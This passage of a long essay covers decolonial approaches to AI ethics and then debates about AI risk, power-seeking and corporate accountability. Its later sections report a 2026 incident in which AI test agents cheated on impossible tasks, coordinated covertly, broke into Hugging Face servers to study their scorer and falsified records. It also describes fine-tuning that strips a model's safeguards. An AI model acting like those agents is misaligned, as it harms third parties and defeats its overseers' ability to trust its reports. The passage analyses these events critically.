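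The rest is less developed. Varshney says that researchers still don't know how to extract values from metaphor, that nobody had yet tried such an orchestrator with a language model, and that no standard tests exist for harms specific to one context. He also doesn't solve the problem of how to score results. A bandit algorithm needs a score, so someone has to decide what counts as a good result before the system can choose between moral systems. Suppose a sixteen-year-old in rural Kenya asks about contraception. Her parents, her church and the health ministry may each want a different answer, and whoever designs the scoring decides whose answer she gets. Varshney points to methods for combining conflicting values, but these can't determine whose values to include.

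In the short workshop paper *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu (2026) raise the related worry that plural approaches to alignment can treat "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as if each had one fixed set of preferences. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator in the same country may want very different things. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to harm, though they present this more as a way to criticise systems than to design them.

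Caste makes the problem more serious, because a person's particular duties in Hindu thought depend partly on social position. Varshney acknowledges the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and notes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. He sides with reformers who think people can separate Hinduism from caste. But people who disagree with those reformers could also contribute to a library open to everyone. To refuse an adapter that teaches contempt for Dalits, the library's managers would need a rule that applies to every community. The common duty not to harm could be that rule, so even this system would need some universal values.

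Varshney regards human extinction as a remote possibility. He adds in a footnote that it is "not obvious" how the risk relates to *brahman*, the ultimate reality that pervades the universe, and *ātman*, the essence of an individual that persists through many lives. Both are eternal, so human extinction would not end them. A believer might therefore see extinction as less final than Bostrom does. But the common duty not to harm living beings would still forbid killing eight billion people.

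### Ubuntu and collective consent

Ubuntu is a sub-Saharan African ethical tradition whose best-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons. In *From Rationality to Relationality*, Sabelo Mhlambi (2020) argued that the harms of automated decisions violate this relational idea of personhood. For example, if a bank's software wrongly refuses a shopkeeper a loan, it also harms her employees, her children and the neighbours who buy from her on credit.

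In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), Mhlambi and Simona Tiribelli criticised the principle of autonomy in many AI ethics codes. They think these codes overlook many ways of violating people's autonomy, as well as harms rooted in colonial history, which fall mainly on people who are already marginalised. They propose a relational account instead, in which people's ability to govern their own lives depends on others.

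The idea has consequences for consent. A woman who sends saliva to a DNA-testing company also reveals something about her brothers and cousins, who did not consent. A developer who accepted the relational view would ask a community, as well as each member, before collecting data about them. Some communities already demand this. After geneticists published San genomes in 2010 without consulting San leaders, San groups in South Africa wrote a code of research ethics, released in 2017. A regulator could write a similar rule for training data.

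Such a rule could also silence people, such as a woman who wants to record her account of a forced marriage when her community's elders do not want it heard. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the community's consent only for data that describes the community as a whole, and by never letting it replace the individual's consent.

Many uses of ubuntu are vaguer than this. According to the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), writers on AI ethics tend to use it to affirm shared values without working out what follows from them, except on some topics, such as consent and privacy. In 2026, the journal *AI & Society* published a paper on AI ethics through a decolonial lens. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, extended the argument to Indigenous ideas of personhood and identity, which she thinks initiatives "for people" or "for good" often overlook.

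### Indigenous protocols

In 2018 Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite published "Making Kin with the Machines", an essay that used Indigenous ideas of kinship to rethink AI design. Two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019 led to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). Davidson (2020) announced it for CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that supported the project. The participants came mainly from Indigenous communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. They write that there is no single Indigenous perspective and that none of them speaks for a community, so the paper combines guidelines with essays, poems and prototypes.

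They use "protocol" to mean guidelines for starting and maintaining a relationship, which may be with a grandparent, an animal or the wind. They ask whether these relationships should include AI systems. They fear that people who value these systems only for their usefulness will come to treat them as masters treat slaves.

The P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design* quotes the group's definition of "ethical" as "aligning with Indigenous perspectives". A developer who followed the guidelines would design a system with a particular community, leave that community in control of its data, and consider the hardware from mining to disposal. One prototype, Hua Kiʻi, was an app that used a phone camera to find the Hawaiian word for an object. The group also cites researchers in New Zealand who based procedures for handling human brain tissue on Māori customary practice. Public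 funders could ask AI researchers who use a community's data to work out similar procedures with that community.

In an Australian follow-up, *Out of the Black Box*, Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) tried to bring Indigenous knowledge into the algorithm itself by testing an Aboriginal kinship system as a selection framework in genetic computing. In genetic computing, a program produces many candidate solutions to a problem, selects some, combines them and repeats. Kinship systems have rules about who may marry whom, so a programmer could use similar rules to decide which candidates to combine. Abdilla and colleagues found the results encouraging, but an engineer would want to know whether kinship-based selection works better than ordinary selection rules, and on which problems.

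The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group says its workshops also led to Abundant Intelligences, a research programme that Lewis helps to lead. In 2023 the programme won a Canadian government grant of about C$23 million, which gives Indigenous researchers a chance to build and test systems instead of only advising on other people's.

Regarding a machine as kin need not involve trusting it. Peoples who regard the ocean as kin have also had to learn when to stay ashore, because the ocean does not return their respect. Kinship may therefore be a less naive model than it seems for dealing with a machine that could kill its makers, even one whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi. For someone worried about superintelligence, though, the protocols lack the experience behind such caution. Fishing communities learned about the sea from storms that some people survived,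 and a superintelligence might leave no survivors.

### Using AI, refusing it and opening it up

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos has long argued for "epistemologies of the South", which recognise knowledge that people developed while struggling against capitalism, colonialism and patriarchy. He accepts modern science as valid knowledge, but not as the only kind. He writes that people need science to get to the moon but Indigenous knowledge to know the biodiversity of a rainforest. His *AI and the Epistemologies of the South* (2024) offers two ways of responding to AI.

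The first proposal is to stay away from AI. AI companies cannot collect knowledge that people pass on face to face without recording it, and Santos imagines communities that live this way as "liberated zones". He admits that they would face further discrimination in a society that depends on AI. A regulator could reduce that discrimination by guaranteeing that anyone can see a doctor or claim a pension without using an AI system.

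The second is to use AI for purposes its makers did not intend. Santos's example is Papa Reo, a language project run by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori in ten days, and the broadcaster used the recordings to build speech recognition. Te Hiku's licence treats it as the guardian of the data, not the owner, and any benefit must go to the people the data came from. Te Hiku handles outsiders' requests for access according to Māori custom.

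A licence protects only the recordings that Te Hiku holds. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model it released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori that it had gathered from the internet. Te Hiku could not stop this, but a government could, by making companies show that they had permission to use such recordings. Santos himself wonders whether a project can oppose colonialism while relying so heavily on tools designed for other purposes. Even so, Papa Reo is the best-developed of these projects. A community chose its purpose, supplied the data and built something its members can use.

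The philosopher Warmhold Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, wants change on a much larger scale. He takes the term "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian thinker Achille Mbembe, for whom decolonisation means removing the barriers that colonial rule put up between people, around land and in the mind. Mollema applies this to AI by calling for the people it affects to share in decisions about it, and for the industry to repair the ecosystems it damages and stop presenting Western knowledge as universal. He warns that companies can turn participation into public relations, and insists that it can't replace democratic decisions. A developer would therefore have to give affected people real power over a project, and a regulator might set up councils of workers or residents, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Dan McQuillan.

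One of Mollema's examples supports the universal values he distrusts. He blames SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud, for the unjust debts and broken families of the Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal, but the tax authority had used a different risk model. SyRI targeted poor neighbourhoods, and their residents benefited when a court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees to everyone.

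### Land, agency and the word "decolonial"

In *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang (2012) argue that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life, which would exclude projects like these. They were criticising educators who spoke of decolonising schools without mentioning Indigenous peoples. They call such talk one of several "moves to innocence", which relieve settlers' guilt while settlers keep the land. A company that adds a Navajo adapter to its chatbot and calls the product decolonised would be making such a move.

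Part of an answer for Varshney and Mollema is in the same article. Tuck and Yang write that decolonisation takes different forms in different colonial situations, and that where colonisers mainly extracted wealth and did not settle, it could involve seizing that wealth. In India or Nigeria, control of data and profits may therefore be more central to decolonisation than land. The objection is harder to answer in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Te Hiku's work helps to restore a language that New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking, which arguably counts as returning "life", but it returns no land. The term "data sovereignty" would describe the work accurately without implying that it achieves more.

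The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò of Cornell University (not Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, the philosopher who writes about reparations and whom Mollema cites) makes a nearly opposite objection in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He accepts "decolonisation" as a word for the end of colonial rule, but rejects using it to condemn every idea or institution that arrived with Europeans, because this ignores what Africans have done with them. Africans have defended constitutional government, written novels in English and practised Christianity for reasons of their own, and he argues that calling these things Western leftovers treats Africans as passive.

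Varshney is vulnerable to this criticism. He attributes the search for universal ethics mainly to the West, yet he also describes schools of thought in precolonial India that based right action on rules, consequences or virtue. If a programmer in Lagos prefers strict individual privacy to communal consent, the theory makes it easy to say that she has absorbed colonial values, which is insulting.

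The best reply is that the programmer has the agency to adopt a foreign model on her own terms only if she has the means to change it. Varshney's library would let her choose a liberal adapter as freely as any other. This reply supports open models and cheap retraining, but it requires giving up the claim that some values are authentically Southern and others colonial.

### Plural values and the problem of control

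Many AI safety researchers think nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful system follow any values. If they are right, it is too early to choose between moral systems. An adapter changes how a model tends to answer, but it doesn't show whether a highly capable model has adopted a community's values or only behaves well while people are watching. Varshney admits that tests are lacking, which makes this harder to find out.

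Retraining a model can also remove its safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents. They found that harmless data could weaken safeguards too, though less severely. A clinic that retrained a model on its own customs might therefore unknowingly make it more likely to help a criminal.

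Varshney considers the objection that models with few controls are dangerous. He cites Rishi Bommasani and colleagues' view that open models add negligible risk, then says that decoloniality means dismantling such "paternalistic" arguments. The first answer dates from 2023 and depends on how capable the models are. The second does not address the danger, because a restriction can be paternalistic and still keep someone from making a weapon, and people in Nairobi could be among the victims.

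Decolonial scholars can give the better reply that control and the choice of values are separate problems, and that solving control would make the choice of values more urgent. The owners of a perfectly controlled superintelligence could impose rule by a few, which Bostrom counted among existential disasters. Work on whose values count can't wait until such a system exists, because its owners might then have no reason to listen.

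Several of these projects also avoid the control problem by staying small. A program that transcribes Māori is the kind of narrow tool that Gebru and Torres recommend. But building a safe tool in one place, or refusing AI there, does not protect anyone from a more dangerous system built elsewhere. People who want to live outside AI therefore have a reason to support limits on the most powerful models. Mollema dismisses warnings of catastrophe as excuses to pour money into the industry, yet he refers approvingly to calls to slow the development of large language models until regulators and the public catch up. His own reason for slowing down is the damage the industry does to ecosystems.

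## Machines or companies as the source of danger, 2017–2026

The companies that build AI systems decide what those systems are for, who may use them and when they go on sale. Since at least 2017, critics have argued that stories about machines escaping control hide these decisions and relieve the companies of responsibility by treating their products as if they acted by themselves.

### The company as a runaway machine

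In a December 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear", the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed an example from Elon Musk in which an AI built to pick strawberries improves itself until it covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this story believable because their own companies already behaved this way. Start-ups try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and capitalism doesn't reward managers for stopping to ask whether this is a good idea.

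Chiang pointed out that people could just as easily imagine a superintelligence as a kind genie, or as a mathematician proving theorems nobody else can follow. He thought executives imagined it as a ruthless monopolist because they had succeeded by being ruthless. He accepted that their fear was probably genuine, but took it as evidence about the executives, not about machines.

Chiang's comparison can also support the people he criticises. A company's employees can object, resign or talk to journalists, yet cigarette makers spent decades selling a product they knew was deadly. If employees with consciences could not restrain a company with a bad goal, a machine without a conscience might be even harder to restrain. Like Cave's history of intelligence, the essay offers an explanation of the fear, but the fear could still be justified.

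Fortune (2023) quoted Timnit Gebru as saying that the idea of language models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". On this view, a company that blames its model for a harmful decision is hiding the choices of the people who selected the data, set the objective and released the product.

In "Artificial Power" (2025), the AI Now Institute, which had published Singh and Vale's essay four years earlier, applied the same reasoning to the whole industry. Its researchers argued that companies use the promise of AGI to dismiss objections. If AGI will soon cure diseases and solve climate change, anyone who objects to a data centre or a monopoly seems short-sighted. They thought people should worry less about whether a chatbot is useful and more about how much unaccountable power its owner has. They wanted companies to prove their products are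 safe before releasing them, and they looked to trade unions and competition law to limit the companies' power.

Attributing agency to a machine doesn't have to excuse its owner. In most American states, someone whose tiger escapes is liable for any injuries it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Lawmakers could treat AI agents the same way. A company would then pay for what its agents did, even if no one had told them to do it, and would have a strong reason not to build agents it could not control.

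### Losing power without a rogue machine

In 2025 some AI safety researchers described dangers much closer to those that worry AI Now. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published "Gradual Disempowerment" that January. Their argument does not need a machine that rebels or deceives anyone:

1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
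2. AI systems become cheaper or better than people in more and more of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that keep relying on people lose out to those that do not, so even reluctant leaders make the change.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to listen to them. Those that profit from AI can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.
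5. People may permanently lose their influence over the future, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

Oil states are a partial precedent for what happens to people whom a powerful economy does not need. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, and many such governments give their citizens little say. Colonial history is a harsher precedent. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers mainly wanted land, not Indigenous people's labour, and so tended to remove or destroy the people who lived on it. Kulveit and his co-authors could learn a great deal from that history.

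That April, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published "AI-Enabled Coups". People who want to seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A leader with an army of AI systems would not face that obstacle. "AI-Enabled Coups" identified three dangers: systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. It recommended that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several institutions.

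Both papers answer part of the critique, because they accept that an obedient machine can be as dangerous as a disobedient one. But Kulveit, Davidson and their co-authors still see the problem differently from AI Now. Kulveit and his co-authors describe humanity as the loser, although the owners of the AI could gain for many years while workers lost. Davidson and his co-authors rely partly on safeguards inside the companies, which AI Now does not trust to police themselves. AI Now also holds that power is already concentrated, whereas both papers are mainly about systems that nobody has built yet.

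### Whether a machine would seek power for itself

The older argument for existential risk depends on machines that seek power for themselves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders have not established this. He separates three claims that they often run together:

- **Goal realisation.** Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** Many intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
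- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** Many would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim supports a prediction of existential catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power might likewise be useful to a machine that still doesn't want it at humanity's expense.

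The usual reply is that engineers may fail to give machines such scruples. Stuart Russell imagines a system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments. Thorstad put this case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He accepts that training can go wrong, as when a simple program rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he doubts that a system trained on a large part of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake.

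This is a good objection to the cancer story, in which the machine interprets an instruction in an absurdly literal way. It applies less to how a system behaves while working on a task, because an agent can understand a rule and still break it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Thorstad also examines a 2021 attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the four states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, an agent that cares about the long run does better by staying on.

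Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind, in which having more options tends to be better for the agent. They then conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad makes three objections:

- **The theorem is about something else.** It shows that agents would often avoid shutdown and keep their options open. An agent could do both in order to save whales, and nothing in the theorem says how much it would harm people to stay on.
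- **Engineers could exploit the same reasoning.** Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland three times out of four, so by this reasoning most agents would go there and count sheep. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is little different from shutdown. But then the number of states says little about what an agent will do.
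- **Training does not assign rewards at random.** Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. There are many other crimes he could commit against her, but that does not make it a matter of luck that he commits none of them.

These objections are good reasons not to use the theorem to predict how real machines will behave, and Turner himself has warned against applying a result about optimal agents to trained ones. But they do not show that machines are unlikely to pursue goals in catastrophic ways. Thorstad expects training to give advanced systems roughly decent values, which many safety researchers doubt.

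His argument also does not rule out gradual disempowerment or AI-enabled coups, since the motive comes from competition in the first and human ambition in the second. Someone who accepts the argument could still think AI very dangerous, but would have more reason to watch the companies and governments that own it.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts on X, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work for weaknesses, publicly agreed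 and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he feared a superintelligence that might emerge as AI systems improved themselves. His figure was a personal estimate, and his post gave no calculation to support it. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", and that the worst present models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure.

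The warnings reached far more people than most AI research does. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The data scientist David Shor reported that 64 per cent of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, replied on the news programme *Democracy Now!* on 1 October, two days after President Trump and several technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that Gebru said the companies were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She accused them of lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture.

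The voluntary standards fit her description, but Coxon's proposals do not. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which no company would choose as a form of self-regulation. People who favor opposite policies can also make the charge of regulatory capture. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* notes that David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. Sacks opposes such rules, while Gebru wants governments to apply the laws they already have.

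In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), a podcast interview published in November, Gebru linked the warnings to the companies' defence contracts and their plans to sell shares to the public. She then said the companies were using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. A company might have reasons to do either at different times, but if selling shares and delaying a sale both count as signs that the warnings are marketing, it is hard to see what would count against that theory.

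Coxon himself is a poor example of marketing. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when employees begin to own their shares, so he had no financial motive to raise the company's value. His former employer may still have gained, since sincere people can help a company look powerful.

Emily Bender, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Gebru and others, had criticised such claims before Coxon resigned. In May she called the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). After September she objected to how journalists chose their experts, saying they believed industry insiders, whether hopeful or frightened, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

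Philip Ball, a British science writer, reported Bender's complaint in Prospect and largely agreed with it. He thought the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger was to challenge their framing of the issue, not their probabilities. The industry had taught people to see its leaders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else could understand, which Ball thought made their fears seem authoritative too. He accepted that AI posed serious risks, including job losses and help with making biological weapons, but pointed out that none of them requires a machine powerful enough to eliminate humanity.

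Ball and Bender are right that building language models doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. A useful estimate would also draw on people who know how power grids fail, how armies obey orders and how epidemics spread. But criticising how the risk of extinction is framed cannot replace an argument about how likely it is.

Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, disputed the danger itself. She told NDTV that extinction "isn't a credible risk" and asked why people were concentrating on one future event instead of the evidence. She recalled that OpenAI had considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although the model now seems quaint. That is a fair reason to distrust the industry's alarms, but a false alarm about a weak model is weak evidence about much stronger ones. OpenAI's main worry in 2019 was also that people would use GPT-2 to produce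 fake news and spam.

Hooker's argument about access is better. She said that large companies calling for a slowdown assume they have the right to set the pace and that everyone else should follow it. If a few American companies agreed on which models were safe enough to sell, a developer in Nairobi or Delhi would have to accept their decision. Hooker also called a slowdown "largely a cosmetic statement", because people already have capable models. That is true of existing models, but Coxon wanted to slow the development of future ones.

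These three opponents agree that a company's fear of AI does not entitle it to build AI first. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. Gebru repeated her objection to the idea that AI is safe only in the right hands. Hooker said that nobody can demand that things stop while claiming to be the only one responsible enough to continue.

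### The break-in at Hugging Face

Coxon called one recent event a "warning shot". In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They describe the following sequence:

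1. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded.
2. Some of the tests were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for each other in the system they used to install software. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.
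3. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of those who received them passed on parts of the work.
4. The agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but they believed that the automatic scorer would read their records and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check, so the cheating would have worked.
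5. The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.
6. Some agents learned to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine.

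Early reports had given a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. METR later reported that the agents were indeed trying to pass a test. It also found that agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one refused. In a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong, below *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an agent calls the attack malicious.

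### Negligence or loss of control

A critic of the companies can attribute the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's mistakes. The company gave agents impossible tasks, reduced their safeguards and let them share a system that was never designed to keep users apart. It then missed the warnings. According to Axios, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

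Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

People who fear loss of control emphasise what the agents did with these openings. Nobody told the agents to communicate, divide up the work or attack another company, and they tried to hide what they had done from the system that judged them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

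That admission also suits OpenAI in one respect, since a story about rogue agents sounds more impressive than one about a badly isolated test. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", borrowing Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until nobody has to accept it.

The two explanations are compatible, since a careless company can lose control of a dangerous system. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is evidence for goal pursuit, because the agents sought access and resources that would help them get a passing score, but not for catastrophic goal pursuit. Gebru's word "unreliable" also fits the agents if it means that they did not keep to their limits, though they were alarmingly good at hacking.

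The explanations do differ about what will happen next, and researchers could test some of their predictions:

| Test | If poor safeguards were the main cause | If the agents' training was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents only solvable tasks | Most stop cheating | Many still cheat when it is easier |
| Forbid them to leave the test system | Nearly all obey | Some recognise the rule and break it |
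| Repair the isolation and monitoring | Break-ins stop | Agents look for new ways out |
| Compare careful and careless companies | Careful companies have few incidents | Careful companies have them too |

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. This could mean that agents trained in similar ways behave alike, or that several companies were careless. Applying the last test therefore requires details of each company's safeguards.

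The most important evidence would be whether a fix that works on one model keeps working on its more capable successors. If it does, the problem looks like ordinary engineering. If each new model circumvents the last fix, the fear of losing control becomes much more plausible.

METR has asked for investigations that could answer some of these questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned remedies would deal with the causes.

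Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the days around the attack. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, so the investigators could not study the period in which it first appeared.

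OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report discloses any other removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Its researchers admit they knew while editing that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their findings. One reader on LessWrong wanted a neutral body with the same access that American investigators have after a plane crash, guaranteed by law if necessary.

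The critique of corporate power is most useful on the question of access to evidence. Companies decide who sees the evidence about their machines, and even someone who worries only about rogue machines needs that evidence.

### What language models understand and what they can do

Some critics go further and doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) calls language models "souped-up versions" of the predictive text on a phone and says there is no hard evidence that they will become anything godlike. This view draws heavily on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots".

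In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Bender, Gebru and their co-authors warned that large models were expensive, used a lot of energy and learned from too much text for anyone to document properly. They also argued that text from the internet over-represents dominant views, so models would repeat racism and other prejudice. In August 2026 Gebru made the same point about Wikipedia, which she called "overwhelmingly Western and male", according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Greater ability does not refute these claims, since a model that can solve difficult mathematical problems can still describe Black people in ways it learned from racist websites.

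The paper's title refers to its claim that language models stitch words together without reference to their meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea in 2020 with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages but has never seen anything they describe. When one islander says that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus does not know what to say.

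Chatbots now answer questions like that sensibly. This counts against any prediction that systems trained on language would fail at such tasks, but it does not settle what understanding is. Bender and Koller wrote about systems that learn from text alone, but companies now also train models on images and reward them for completing tasks. The agents in ExploitGym ran commands and saw the results, which the octopus could not do.

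Other research suggests that training a model to predict can produce more than imitation. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, its predictions changed to match. A critic can reply that representing a board of 64 squares is much less than understanding what a bear is. Still, the experiment makes it harder to argue that such models only track which symbols tend to occur together.

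The argument about danger depends on what systems can do. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later OpenAI's agents took control of a machine at Hugging Face. The intrusion was real whether or not the agents understood the word "server". In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified.

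These achievements make it risky for critics to base their arguments on AI remaining weak, though none of them shows that a system could overpower humanity. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that November that "the risk isn't the software" but "the technofascists", and added that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving. If that prediction turned out to be wrong, her warning about authoritarian rule would still hold and would become more urgent, because a government with more capable machines needs fewer people to obey it.

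The charge that companies exaggerate is true only if their products are weaker than they claim. The demand that companies answer for what their products do, and the objection to a few people controlling those products, can hold even if the companies' claims are accurate. Gebru repeated the objection about control in an interview with CNN, which Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises. She said that talk of autonomous machines and rivalry with China draws attention away from the concentration of power, and she urged citizens to take part in deciding what gets built.

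Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, combined the two sides' concerns that November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had warned that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. Fithian agreed with the main point of the warning but noted that Wang had not offered to slow his own company or asked the government to intervene. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and governments to negotiate an agreement with China. He added that this would mean "taking power out of industry leaders' hands".
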